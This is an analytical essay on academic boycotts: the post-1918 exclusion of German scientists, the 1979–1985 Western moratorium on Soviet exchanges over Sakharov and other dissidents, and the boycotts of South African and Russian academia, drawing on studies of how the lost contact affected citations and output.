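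### How the academies enforced the boycott

In October 1918, weeks before the armistice, Allied scientists met at the Royal Society in London. They declared that they could not resume personal relations with their enemies until the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire) could rejoin "the concert of civilized nations". Further conferences in Paris and Brussels led to the founding of the International Research Council in July 1919. *The International Research Council and Its Unions* (Fox, 2019) describes how delegates from twelve Allied nations designed the council to control international relations in science through a union for each discipline. The council's statutes excluded the former Central Powers. Neutral countries disliked this but joined because they feared isolation. Each country's votes depended on its population, including its colonies, so the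 large Allied countries controlled the council.

Many organisers with no formal tie to the council also kept Germans out. In 1919 no German scientist attended any international conference. Organisers excluded Germans from about 85% of such conferences in 1920, about 60% in 1921 and 1922, and about half in 1924 and 1925. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912, but none to the 1920 congress in Strasbourg, which France had just regained from Germany, or to the 1924 congress in Toronto. The Solvay Conferences, small meetings of leading physicists, invited only one German, Albert Einstein. He declined in 1924 because the organisers had not invited his German colleagues.

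German journals still reached the United States, but slowly. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the delay using the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each issue when it arrived. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. The delay was about 500 days in 1917, 150 in 1919 and 100 in the early 1920s. Scientists also lost their main guide to foreign work, the *International Catalogue of Scientific Literature*, which had listed nearly every new paper but stopped publication after 1914.

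### Opponents in neutral and Allied countries

In 1922 Sweden proposed inviting the former Central Powers to join the council, but the Allied majority voted the proposal down. In September 1925 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and his brother Harald, a mathematician, told an official of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American funder of science, that the Scandinavian countries would probably leave if the boycott continued. *Opposition to the Boycott of German Mathematics in the Early 1920s* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2011) reports that they said the Germans were as important to them scientifically as any other nation. *Hendrik Lorentz, Robert Millikan, and interwar reconciliation*, in Physics Today, describes how these two physicists, one Dutch and one American, also tried to make peace through a League of Nations committee.

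Some Allied scientists refused to take part in the boycott. The British mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1921 that he would attend no congress that shut out particular countries, "for good reasons or for bad". The Americans had offered to host the 1924 mathematics congress in New York, but most American mathematicians would not support a congress without Germans, so it moved to Toronto. Oswald Veblen of Princeton and others stayed away in protest. In Australia, a conference of the National Research Council unanimously favoured ending the ban, according to a 1922 newspaper report headed *The Ban Should Be Lifted*.

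Organisers who invited German scientists risked losing French and Belgian ones. When Edinburgh hosted an international physiology congress, Belgian and French physiologists threatened to stay away if Germans came. According to Physiology News, the organisers, led by Edward Sharpey-Schafer, who had lost two sons in the war, still invited physiologists from every country. The strongest support for the boycott came from countries that Germany had invaded, so ending it early would have meant overruling the people with the best reason for it.

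Edwin Bidwell Wilson, an American applied mathematician, made a practical case against excluding Germans to Émile Picard, the French mathematician who led the council. Wilson admitted in December 1924 that he disliked the Germans and would rather meet the French if he could not meet both. But he reported that most American mathematicians wanted congresses with both. Many had studied in Germany or worked mainly with Germans, so they did not consider a congress without Germans international. Wilson thought it might be better to hold no congresses than one-sided ones.

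### The repeal and the German counter-boycott

The council narrowly kept its exclusion clause in 1925, then repealed it at a special meeting in Brussels in June 1926. By then Germany was about to join the League of Nations, and improved relations had made the clause hard to defend. Nothing suggests that the council was responding to an apology from German scientists.

The German academies turned down the invitation to join. The German government wanted them to accept as part of its policy of reconciliation, but failed to persuade the leading scholars. Some German scientists and institutions had already begun a counter-boycott, refusing to resume cooperation with those who had excluded them. Siegmund-Schultze prints a letter from March 1922 by Edmund Landau, a number theorist at Göttingen, who wrote that he had sent his books and papers to French colleagues throughout the war and only one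 had thanked him. Around the time of the Strasbourg congress, his "dignity" had forced him to stop sending them to the others. He added that contact with leading colleagues in England, America, Poland and Italy had long since resumed.

The quarrel continued after the ban ended. In 1928 the mathematics congress in Bologna admitted everyone, and 106 Germans attended, the largest delegation after Italy's. But two prominent German mathematicians, Ludwig Bieberbach and Erhard Schmidt, refused to go, partly because the programme included an excursion to land that Italy had taken from Austria after the war. Picard also stayed away, according to *Mathematics knows no other homeland than the realm of culture*. Germany did not join the international mathematical union until after the Second World War.

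### Whether German scientists changed their conduct

Many signatories of the manifesto later regretted it. The jurist Hans Wehberg wrote to the 78 who were still alive. According to *Tragic Mistake*, a newspaper report of the time, 39 expressed regret, 16 stood by the manifesto and 23 did not answer. Other accounts, such as *Aufruf an die Kulturwelt*, cite a 1921 *New York Times* report that some 60 regretted signing. That figure probably includes those who did not answer, since 39 and 23 make 62.

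There is little reason to credit the boycott for these regrets. The economist Lujo Brentano said he had agreed by telegraph to add his name and was dismayed when he saw the text. Others had believed in 1914 that Germany was defending itself, or learned later that its army had committed atrocities they had denied. In the reported replies, no one mentions the boycott. Some of the replies came from writers and musicians, whom a ban on scientists hardly affected. Wehberg thought false pride had kept many from admitting their mistake in public. A boycott could easily strengthen that pride by making an apology look like surrender.

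The boycott also gave German scientists little reason to behave differently. It excluded people by nationality, so a chemist who disowned the manifesto or gave up weapons work was still barred from the next congress. Its declared condition was about the standing of whole countries, which no scientist could change alone. The Swedish academy awarded Haber the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making ammonia, so the boycotters could not present a united judgment on the man who had led the gas programme.

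The boycott did more for the Allies' professional aims. Its organisers moved international science into bodies that worked in French and English, and according to the 2013 article, the boycott caused a lasting decline of German as a scientific language. But the rise of American science and the Nazi expulsion of scholars in the 1930s also contributed to that decline, so the boycott's share is uncertain.

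### What the loss of contact cost

Iaria and colleagues studied what happened to medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics when the two camps stopped exchanging ideas. They collected the papers that 160 leading journals published between 1900 and 1930, with their references. Most papers did not list where the author worked, so they built a census of the world's university professors from the 1900 and 1914 editions of a German directory and used it to assign authors to countries.

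For each paper, they sorted the references to work from the previous five years into three groups: work from the author's own country, from other countries in the same camp, and from the opposing camp. They then compared the groups before and after 1914. References to the opposing camp fell by 0.22 relative to references to work from the author's own country, or about 85% of their pre-war share.

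This means that citations to the opposing camp's recent work roughly halved, which is a large loss, but not that they fell by 85%. Because the three shares add up to about one, the published estimates imply that the opposing camp's share fell from about 26% to 13% while the home share rose from about 60% to 70%. The gap between them widened from 34 points to 56, which is the reported 22-point increase.

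Most of the fall in citations of enemy research seems to reflect ignorance of new work rather than refusal to cite it. The researchers looked at references to enemy papers that had appeared before the war. These did not drop after 1914, as they should have if scientists were punishing the enemy.

"Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production" examines whether losing touch with the other camp's research harmed scientists' work, using data on 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. It compares fields that had relied on the other camp's best research, meaning the top 1% by later citations, with fields that had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany, where their field was strongest. Before the war, 32% of their references to top research were to work from the opposing camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914 the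 biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists depended even more on the other camp, and their output fell by an estimated 55% relative to a field that relied entirely on top research from home.

Using biologists as the comparison group removes the effect of anything that slowed all scientists equally, such as the call-up of students. The results also held when the researchers left out chemists, many of whom had switched to weapons work, and when they adjusted for each country's war deaths. A test using only American fields, where the war did least damage, shows an effect in the same direction but is statistically weaker.

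The quality of research suffered too. Scientists who had relied on the opposing camp's top research became much less likely to write a paper that led to a Nobel nomination, and they introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Losing access to the top 1% of research reduced output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3%.

Both sides lost because each had been using the other's work. Allied scientists lost touch with Germany, and German scientists lost touch with Britain, France and the United States, which together had produced a large part of the best pre-war research. A ban on meetings cannot block knowledge in only one direction. The two studies differ on which side cut its citations more. Iaria and Waldinger found the larger rise in bias on the German side, whereas Iaria and colleagues, using revised data and methods, found somewhat stronger effects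 among the Allies.

### Separating the boycott from the war

The main comparison begins in 1914, so it combines four years of war with seven years of boycott. When Iaria and colleagues split the period, the relative fall in citations was 0.22 during the war, 0.25 during the boycott and 0.19 from the end of the boycott to 1930. The difference between the first two figures is smaller than the margin of error. On this evidence, the boycott kept the two camps as far apart as the war had left them but did not clearly widen the gap.

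Iaria and Waldinger's earlier working paper gives the boycott a larger role. It measures bias against enemy papers as how much less likely an author was to cite a recent paper from the enemy camp than one from his own. Among Allied authors, this bias was above its pre-war level by more than 30% during the war, almost 80% in 1919–1921 and more than 50% in 1922–1925. Among authors from Germany and the other Central Powers, it was above its pre-war level by more than 140% in 1919–1921 and 47% in 1922–1925. In both camps it then returned to normal. The bias was highest when organisers excluded Germans most strictly and faded as they relented, as one would expect if the boycott did harm of its own.

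Even so, the war itself caused some of the 1919–1921 peak. A paper from 1919 could cite work from 1915 onwards, much of it published when journals took more than a year to arrive. Germany's post-war inflation also made foreign journals expensive, whatever the academies decided. The two studies disagree about the years after 1926. Iaria and Waldinger found that the bias returned to its pre-war level, whereas Iaria and colleagues found that most of the wartime fall in relative citations persisted.

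The boycott's share of the lost output is even harder to determine. Iaria and colleagues report one average effect for all the years after 1914, and the output of scientists who had relied on the other camp's top research had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. A broken research tradition may take that long to rebuild, or the war may have caused most of the damage. The 30% loss among American biochemists is therefore best read as the combined effect of the war and the boycott. A boycott today would leave most papers available online, so the harm would come mainly from lost meetings and joint work, as in recent studies of reduced contact between American and Chinese scientists.

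## The moratorium on Soviet exchanges over Andrei Sakharov

The boycott of German scientists set a condition that no individual scientist could meet. In 1979 and 1980, thousands of Western scientists refused to work with the Soviet Union over a more specific grievance, its treatment of three named colleagues. In the clearest example of a partial boycott, the US National Academy of Sciences joined the protest by suspending its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but later opened talks with it about nuclear weapons.

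### The trials of 1978

In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords, an agreement among 35 countries that included promises on human rights. The following May the physicist Yuri Orlov, the computer specialist Anatoly Shcharansky and others founded a group in Moscow to check whether their government was keeping those promises. In 1978 Soviet courts gave both men long sentences, including seven years in a labour camp for Orlov. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in *The social responsibility of scientists* (1981) that officials locked Orlov's lawyer in a side room for part of the trial.

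Physicists in Berkeley, California, formed Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky (SOS). Sessler, one of the founders, recalls in *Physicists and the Eternal Struggle for Human Rights* (1995) that they chose a moratorium on cooperation "with much misgiving" because it went against scientific tradition. They expected it to work because the Soviet Union needed foreign contacts to keep its science first-rate. More than 2,400 Americans signed, including 13 Nobel laureates. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that most signers promised to withhold all personal cooperation until Orlov and Shcharansky were free. Others kept the option of joining existing exchanges but said they would avoid conferences in the Soviet Union and oppose any growth in exchanges.

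The Communist Party's Secretariat, whose members included Mikhail Gorbachev, commissioned an article in *Pravda* denouncing the pledge, according to the Hoover Institution's guide to the group's papers, *Scientists For Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky records*. SOS also received a smuggled letter of praise from Sakharov and Naum Meiman, who wrote on behalf of many dissidents.

### The pledge of 1980

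Sakharov helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, then campaigned against nuclear testing and for human rights, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. On 22 January 1980, after he protested the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and put a policeman at his door.

SOS added Sakharov's name to its own and wrote a new pledge, which Siegelman (1980), in *Letters to the Editor*, asked American political scientists to support. Signers promised not to visit the Soviet Union or receive Soviet scientists and engineers in their laboratories. They could still communicate personally with Soviet scientists to promote human rights and world peace. The moratorium would run from 12 May 1980, the anniversary of the founding of Orlov's group, to the end of a conference opening in Madrid that November, where governments would review compliance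 with the Helsinki Accords. SOS would decide what to do next based partly on what happened there. Sessler puts the number of signers at 7,900 in 44 countries, and the Hoover Institution at more than 8,000.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), under Frank von Hippel, offered a narrower pledge. *FAS Adopts Sakharov* (1980) asked scientists to refuse official exchanges until Sakharov's release, but they could still send reprints, see Soviet colleagues privately and attend meetings on war and peace such as Pugwash. Von Hippel said he wanted pressure, not "punishment", and the pledge would lapse as soon as Sakharov regained his rights.

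The Federation polled 1,280 members of the National Academy of Sciences. Of the 260 who replied within about eight days, 75% chose the pledge, and half were willing to go further and cut off federally funded exchanges. The supporters were only about 15% of those polled, and members who cared about the case probably answered sooner, but that was still a large number of eminent scientists to sign up in a week.

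### What the Academy suspended and what it kept

Nine days after Sakharov's exile, the Academy's president, Philip Handler, testified before the U.S. Helsinki Commission (1980), a body of legislators and officials that monitors the Helsinki Accords. He said the Academy would defer joint seminars but leave individual visits to each scientist's conscience. A scientist due to travel had asked Handler what he would do in his place, and Handler had replied that he would not go.

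In February the Academy's council voted by 10 to 3 to suspend all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). Some of the three dissenters had apparently wanted a longer suspension. The first meeting affected was a conference on lasers in Arizona, to which the organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviets. The council later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985. Individual visits continued during that time.

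The council exempted talks on arms control, which it considered too important to stop. Handler had tentatively agreed on a working group with the president of the Soviet Academy in September 1979, before Sakharov's exile. In May 1980, while the suspension was in force, the U.S. Academy set up a committee of 16 under Marvin Goldberger, president of the California Institute of Technology, and proposed talks to the Soviets that summer.

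Party documents in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) show that on 16 December 1980 the Secretariat approved preliminary talks and told the Soviet Academy to submit its delegates and their instructions for approval. In its request, the Soviet Academy had said that an American counterpart saw the talks as one way to restore the meetings that the Americans had broken off. Moscow may therefore have hoped that the exemption would end the boycott, but the suspension of seminars lasted more than four years longer.

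Arms control specialists from the two academies held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and began regular closed meetings in January 1982. By early 1983 they were discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons, according to Physics Today. Evgeny Velikhov, who would arrange the seismic project in 1986, chaired the Soviet group. In *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997), he said that all his experience with the United States started with this committee. Exempting the talks from the moratorium therefore had a real benefit, although he might have met American physicists some other way.

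Jeanloz and Harrington (2005), leaders of the American committee, write in *International Security & Arms Control Committee Celebrates 25th Anniversary* that the committee helped keep discussion of arms control alive at a time of high tension. They do not name a government decision that the early talks changed. The National Academies go further, saying that the committee provided communication "when no other channel existed", but this overlooks Pugwash.

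The Academy's choice of what to suspend made sense as a protest. *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history of the exchanges by the Academy's own research arm, the National Research Council, says the joint workshops were highly visible and signalled that cooperation between adversaries was acceptable. Cancelling them withdrew that signal. The arms control meetings were private, so the Soviet government could gain little publicity from them.

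### The arguments for staying away and for going

Supporters of a full boycott thought that contact helped the persecutors. Don Ritter, a congressman who had spent a year in Moscow as an exchange scientist, told the Helsinki Commission hearing that Soviet leaders were seeking legitimacy through scientific meetings and the Olympic Games. Valentin Turchin, a physicist who had led the Moscow section of Amnesty International before emigrating, made the fullest case in testimony that the Federation of American Scientists printed. He argued that foreign prestige matters to a dictatorship because it must keep justifying its power. He thought the "doves" in the Kremlin were no more liberal than the hawks, only more respectful of the West's ability to hit back, so friendly gestures strengthened the hawks. Turchin wanted scientists to suspend all contacts for a set period, perhaps a year, and then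 decide from Soviet behaviour whether to continue.

Turchin had urged American scientists to boycott a scientific forum in Hamburg that February, but Handler, who led the American delegation, refused. "If we stop talking, we will have given up," he wrote. He still welcomed boycotters, because he could report their anger to the Soviet delegates. The Federation also saw a use in having some scientists go to Moscow to complain while others refused to go. Nature reported that the forum's final statement did not mention Sakharov but called respect for human rights one of the foundations of better cooperation. The result was modest, but the Soviet delegates had wanted to discuss only science.

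Opponents of a boycott also feared that it would abandon the dissidents. Visitors could reach scientists whom the state had isolated, including refuseniks, who had been denied permission to emigrate. But the authorities could prevent such contact. In 1980 Soviet police jailed David Apirion, an American microbiologist, for a night after he openly visited refuseniks and raised their cause in a lecture (Doel 2025, *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*). He never took part in the exchanges again and condemned them as unethical. In November 1983 the Soviets expelled another exchange visitor, apparently to stop him lecturing to refuseniks, according to Physics Today's *Soviets expel Zabusky before lecture to 'refusenik' scientists*. Official exchange visits to the United States did little for dissidents either, since only approved Soviet scientists could travel.

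Sakharov supported the boycott from exile. In his 1981 article he wrote that protecting innocent people made it permissible, and in many cases necessary, to adopt measures such as "an interruption of scientific contacts or other types of boycotts". He also asked for publicity and for Western officials to raise cases in person, because Soviet leaders probably never saw most letters of protest. He did not insist on a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Before the Games he said that he respected the motives of those calling for one, but he asked teams to adopt named prisoners and demand their release, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

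Sakharov made a firm exception for arms control. In 1975, outside a friend's trial, he said it was "absolutely unacceptable" to make disarmament negotiations conditional on good conduct, even for the sake of human rights. The physicist Sidney Drell quotes this statement in a tribute printed with Sakharov's article. The Academy's partial boycott was therefore close to what Sakharov wanted. But he did not think highly of the scientists Moscow sent to arms control meetings. In a 1982 letter to Pugwash, quoted in *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, he called the Soviet delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine".

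### Whether the protest protected or freed Sakharov

The best evidence that scientists' pressure worked comes from threats to cut contact. In September 1973, during a press campaign against Sakharov, Handler cabled the Soviet Academy that harassing or detaining Sakharov would severely damage relations between the two countries' scientists. Sakharov stayed in Moscow for another six years, and Handler believed the cable had given him "some small measure of protection".

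In February 1980 the Federation published its poll partly to deter the Soviet Academy from expelling Sakharov at a meeting on 4 March. His stepdaughter, Tanya Yankelevich, said that some senior Soviet scientists planned to miss the meeting because they feared that Western colleagues would shun them if the Academy expelled him. The Academy did not expel him. Sakharov wrote in memoirs excerpted in Time's *Sakharov* that the intervention of Handler and other scientists might have prevented further steps against him.

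The boycott had less visible effect on the punishments already in force. Orlov and Shcharansky stayed in captivity for seven years after the first pledge, and Sakharov's treatment got worse. The KGB stole his notebooks, and in 1985 a Gorky hospital force-fed him for months while he was on hunger strike. Three successive Soviet leaders died in office without releasing any of the three men.

All three gained their freedom in 1986, after Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. Shcharansky left early that year in a prisoner exchange. Orlov left in the autumn as part of a deal that also freed an American journalist and an accused Soviet spy. On 16 December Gorbachev decided that Sakharov could return to Moscow and continue his scientific and human rights work.

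Gorbachev had known about the scientists' protest since 1979, so the pledge alone cannot explain his decision to release Sakharov seven years later. According to Time, he at first defended the treatment of Sakharov, then changed his mind. He wanted better relations with the West, and by the summer of 1986 he was letting American seismologists work near the Soviet test site. Sakharov also made his release easier that autumn by writing to Gorbachev and offering to make no more public statements except when he could not remain silent. In early December the dissident Anatoly Marchenko died in prison after a long hunger strike, which may have made another death in custody look more dangerous.

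Participants in the boycott have given it varying amounts of credit. Days after the decision, Sessler told Mervis, in *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists*, that the Soviets were "moving to solve some of these problems themselves". In 1995 he wrote that SOS had accomplished its goals. The historian Rhéaume (1999), in *Science et droits de l'homme*, concludes that Western scientists' protests played a crucial role in Sakharov's release. He relied heavily on the SOS archive and on interviews with American, French and British scientists, who could tell him what they had done but not why Gorbachev acted. The protests probably gave Soviet leaders more reason to release Sakharov from Gorky, but only Gorbachev seems to have found the reasons sufficient.

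The Academy had already ended its suspension by then. In 1985 its council concluded that contacts with the Soviet Academy had become too weak for it to get the Soviets to intervene in human rights cases, and it restored the full programme while Sakharov was still in exile. Soviet officials then began answering questions about persecuted scientists, though usually to say that they could not help. At a joint press conference in Moscow around 1988, the Soviet Academy's president admitted that the country's human rights record was unsatisfactory. The National Research Council considers this probably the most significant direct effect of the Academy's stand, but it could equally have resulted from Gorbachev's reforms or the decision to resume contact.

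### What the suspension cost

The suspension did little direct harm to scientific exchange. It stopped four meetings in its first six months and discouraged new proposals, but the two academies had held only 23 workshops by 1981. In 1980 the academies' programme sent about 30 scientists a year in each direction. Most of the 8,000 signers would therefore probably never have travelled under it, although many could have attended conferences or received visitors by other routes.

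Exchange visits fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s. The National Research Council attributes this to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the visits. The American government had separate reasons for reducing contact after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it let a general exchange agreement lapse in 1980, according to the Heritage Foundation. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the scientists' boycott on research, as economists have measured the effect of the loss of contact after 1914.

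The larger potential loss was access to Soviet work. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, told the Helsinki Commission that Soviet fusion results had saved the United States up to two years of experiments and about $10 million. Press was defending a programme he helped run, but his figures show that the United States benefited too. Much of this work continued. Doel reports that many American participants remember the 1980s as a golden age of joint research, partly because scientists had spent the previous two decades building contacts. In 1980, some American climate researchers refused on principle to attend a symposium in Siberia, while four others went.

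Any gain in security from the suspension was probably small too. In 1982 an Academy panel under Dale Corson of Cornell University examined how American technology was reaching the Soviet military and found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for an insignificant part of the problem. The panel also found that the Soviets had sometimes used the academies' exchanges to gather information outside the agreed subjects. The suspension did little to prevent this because it stopped group seminars but not individual visits.

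## The academic boycotts of South Africa and Russia

The scientists who cut ties over Sakharov wanted the Soviet government to release three men, but the boycotts of South Africa and Russia had much wider aims. From 1965 until the early 1990s, academics in many countries shunned South African universities in the hope of ending apartheid, the system of racial segregation and white minority rule. Since February 2022, Western governments, universities and publishers have cut off Russian institutions over the invasion of Ukraine. Both academic boycotts were a small part of much larger sanctions, so it is hard to tell what they achieved.

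### What the South African boycott refused

The African National Congress, the leading movement against apartheid, first called for an academic boycott in 1958. British academics took up the idea in 1965, after the South African government barred two left-wing lecturers, Jack Simons and Eddie Roux, from teaching and publishing. The academics signed a pledge not to take posts at South African universities that practised racial discrimination. *Launching an academic boycott of South Africa*, from the British Anti-Apartheid Movement's Forward to Freedom archive, gives the number of signatories as 509.

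Most signers gave up little by making the pledge, but later refusals went further. Lancaster and Haricombe list eight kinds of refusal in *The Academic Boycott of South Africa*. Scholars declined to visit, collaborate or examine theses, some journals turned down manuscripts, and some foreign universities stopped recognising South African degrees. Trinity College Dublin threatened staff who worked with South Africans with censure or dismissal. The governments of Japan, India, Finland and the Soviet Union routinely refused South Africans visas.

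The refusal to supply books was especially controversial. American trade sanctions of 1986 exempted books and journals, but Denmark embargoed them, and University Microfilms International, an American company, stopped supplying dissertations. Some librarians returned South African requests for photocopies with anti-apartheid slogans scribbled on them.

Conference organisers sometimes had to choose which scholars to lose, as in the 1920s, when French and Belgian scientists refused to meet Germans. In 1986 the organisers of the World Archaeological Congress in Southampton told all South African and Namibian participants they would not be welcome. According to *Moral?* (Davis, 2002), Indian and African participants were already pulling out. Martin Hall, a deputy vice-chancellor of the University of Cape Town, later pointed out that archaeologists inside South Africa had by then published radiocarbon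 dates showing that black South Africans had lived in the country for 1,000 years longer than official accounts claimed.

The academic boycott of South Africa was a late addition to a campaign mainly about trade and weapons. According to AAM Archives' *A Dramatic Decade*, the Anti-Apartheid Movement campaigned for an arms embargo, which the British government applied only in part. The movement also extended its effort to isolate South Africa to sport, the arts and academia. South Africa missed every Olympic Games from 1964 to 1988. In December 1980 the United Nations General Assembly asked all states to end academic collaboration with the country.

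### The survey of South African scholars

Lancaster and Haricombe surveyed South African academics in 1990 and 1991 and published the full results in *Out in the Cold* (1995). They sent questionnaires to 900 randomly chosen staff at 21 universities, split equally between the sciences, social sciences and humanities, and received 513 replies. They also interviewed 42 academics in person and surveyed 28 research libraries, of which 23 replied.

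About 57% of the respondents had felt some effect of the boycott. The most common complaints, each reported by about 30%, were that foreign scholars refused to visit and that information was hard to obtain. Conferences abroad had turned away 15% of respondents, 9% had trouble collaborating with foreign colleagues, and foreign publishers had rejected manuscripts from 6%. Scholars in the humanities and arts reported effects most often, but scientists were more likely to call them severe.

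Most people got around the obstacles, for example by ordering books through third parties in less hostile countries, which took longer and cost more. Lancaster and Haricombe conclude that the boycott was "more of an irritation than a true obstacle to scholarly progress". It even did some good, as lecturers who could not easily get foreign textbooks wrote their own, better suited to South Africa, and some departments replaced Dutch literature with South African literature.

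The figures probably understate the effects, because some scholars stopped applying to foreign conferences or submitting to certain journals. Suspicion was common in the interviews, with scholars wondering whether editors had rejected their papers for political reasons or foreign suppliers had deliberately sent them dead biological samples. Many felt isolation had made colleagues at home quarrel more. The survey covered only people still working in South African universities, so it missed anyone who had emigrated to escape the isolation.

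South African libraries suffered more from the economic sanctions than from the academic boycott. Musiker, who ran the library of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg for 20 years and saw the effects himself, reports in *Book Reviews* that the sanctions drove down the value of the rand and badly disrupted library budgets. British libraries kept lending to South African ones throughout.

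Studies of publication output do not show clear damage either. Sooryamoorthy's *Science and scientific collaboration in South Africa* finds that science and collaboration kept growing under apartheid despite the boycott. Other counts, however, show that the number of South African papers barely changed from the mid-1980s until about 2004. This stagnation continued for a decade after apartheid ended, so the boycott is unlikely to have been its main cause.

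### How opponents of apartheid saw the boycott

Archbishop Desmond Tutu supported the academic boycott and thought it had done the most good at the "so-called liberal universities". He believed they had expected acceptance abroad simply because they admitted some black students, and that the boycott "helped to knock sense into their heads". As conditions eased, he wanted foreign academics to reward first the universities that had taken risks, such as the University of the Western Cape. The survey fits his account in one respect, since staff at the English-language universities, where most liberal opposition was, reported more effects than staff at the Afrikaans ones, though staff at the mostly black universities reported the fewest.

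Other opponents of apartheid thought the boycott hurt the wrong people. In 1986 the Irish writer Conor Cruise O'Brien went to the University of Cape Town and presented his visit as solidarity with its staff and students. Supporters of the boycott replied that academic freedom had to give way to the larger freedoms that most South Africans lacked. That year a *Cape Times* editorial warned that the boycott helped right-wingers who also wanted to cut the universities off from the world.

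Solomon Benatar, a professor of medicine at Cape Town, proposed a compromise in which foreigners would support institutions that opposed apartheid and boycott those that practised it. The National Medical and Dental Association, an anti-apartheid group of health workers, also came to favour selective support, though it accepted the moral and political case for the boycott. Lancaster and Haricombe report two objections to this compromise, that it would be hard to administer and that it would mean accepting that a journal may reject a scholar's work because of her politics.

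Lancaster and Haricombe call the boycott "more a symbolic gesture than an effective agent of change". Their survey is better evidence that it was symbolic than that it was ineffective, because they asked scholars about obstacles to research, which tells us little about whether isolation changed anyone's politics. The boycott was also largely meant to be symbolic. In an essay on university boycotts, Georgiou places it within a programme to isolate and delegitimise the South African state. Tutu's testimony suggests that it had some moral effect on liberal universities. There is no good evidence that it influenced the government, which had much more reason to worry about trade, loans and unrest. The ANC has credited boycotts in general with helping to end apartheid, but not the academic boycott in particular.

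### How the West cut ties with Russian science

After Russia invaded Ukraine, governments made most of the cuts to scientific cooperation. Orlova (2026), who runs T-invariant, a media outlet for Russian scientists at home and abroad, describes them in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*. In March 2022 the European Commission froze payments to Russian organisations under its research programmes and stopped signing new contracts with them. In April the European Union ended the participation of Russian state bodies altogether. In June the White House told federal agencies to wind down cooperation with Russian state research institutions. In August the US Treasury sanctioned two leading technical universities, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and Skoltech, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had helped to found. By April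 2026 at least one Western sanctions list included 55 Russian research and educational organisations.

Universities and laboratories also imposed boycotts. The Free University and the Technical University in Berlin cut ties with their Russian partners. DESY, a German particle physics laboratory, banned joint publications with sanctioned institutions and told its scientists not to attend conferences where those institutions' staff were present, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025).

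CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took longer. Its council decided at the end of 2023 to let its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes lapse in 2024. CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, because that is an international organisation. It had worked with Soviet scientists throughout the Cold War, and had previously excluded only Serbia and Montenegro, in 1993, when a UN Security Council decision required it.

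About 15 major publishers stopped selling to research organisations in Russia and Belarus. The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that the country had lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription-based research, though Russians could still read open-access papers or ask authors for copies. Most journals kept accepting Russian manuscripts despite appeals from Ukrainian scientists.

Many Russian university rectors signed a letter supporting the war. Several Western institutions had already broken off contact by then, but the letter gave them a justification. More than 9,000 Russian scientists had signed an open letter against the war in February 2022. Orlova reports that officers of the FSB, the Russian security service, are still pressing signatories to withdraw their names.

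### Collaboration, output and the turn to China

Russia's research links with the West were weakening before 2022. Times Higher Education's *Russian tension with West ‘further weakening’ research links* reports that the share of Russian publications with a foreign co-author fell from 28.2% in 2013 to 23.6% in 2017. The share fell partly because Russia's total output grew by 81% over those years, mostly through papers with no foreign co-author.

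Yang Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, used 1.5 million Russian publications from 2000 to 2023 to measure how international collaboration shifted between regions. He followed scholars who had published in Russia before 2014 and gave only Russian affiliations afterwards. Western and Northern Europe accounted for 40.7% of their international collaborations in 2013, 35.0% in 2021 and 30.0% in 2023. That share fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year before the full-scale invasion and 2.5 points a year after it. The share of East and Southeast Asia, mainly China, more than doubled, from 5.5% in 2013 to 12.6% in 2023.

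Other counts agree that China is now Russia's main partner. Chinese scientists ranked first among foreign co-authors of Russian researchers in 2024, according to Vedomosti's *Китай стал главным научным партнером России по публикациям* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war*, using data from the analytics company Clarivate, puts China's share at 7.4% in 2023, whereas Orlova gives 22% by 2026. These figures can both be roughly right if the first is a share of all Russian papers and the second a share of those with a foreign co-author. Clarivate's data show that only a third of Russian papers now have a foreign co-author, and 7.4% is about 22% of a third.

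There is more disagreement about whether foreigners stopped working with Russian scientists. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*, argue that Clarivate's figures overstate the isolation. They found that Russia's output of papers had dropped sharply since the start of 2022, while the proportion with foreign co-authors stayed fairly steady. They conclude that joint papers fell mainly because Russians published less overall, which they attribute to repression and scientists leaving the country. One member of the team used to work for the Russian science ministry. Their result is still plausible for the early years, but papers from 2022 and 2023 often report work that began before the invasion. Sanctions could also have lowered total output by cutting off equipment and journals, so it is not clear that the fall had internal causes.

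Zhang and colleagues do find that collaboration with Russia collapsed in particle physics, which depends on large shared machines and agreements between states. Before 2022, Russia ranked between fifth and seventh among the countries publishing most with CERN, but it dropped to 16th in their count of 2023 papers. Russia's joint work with NASA in astronomy held up. They suggest that partners cut ties more readily where Russia was easy to replace, whereas NASA depended on Russian expertise in space.

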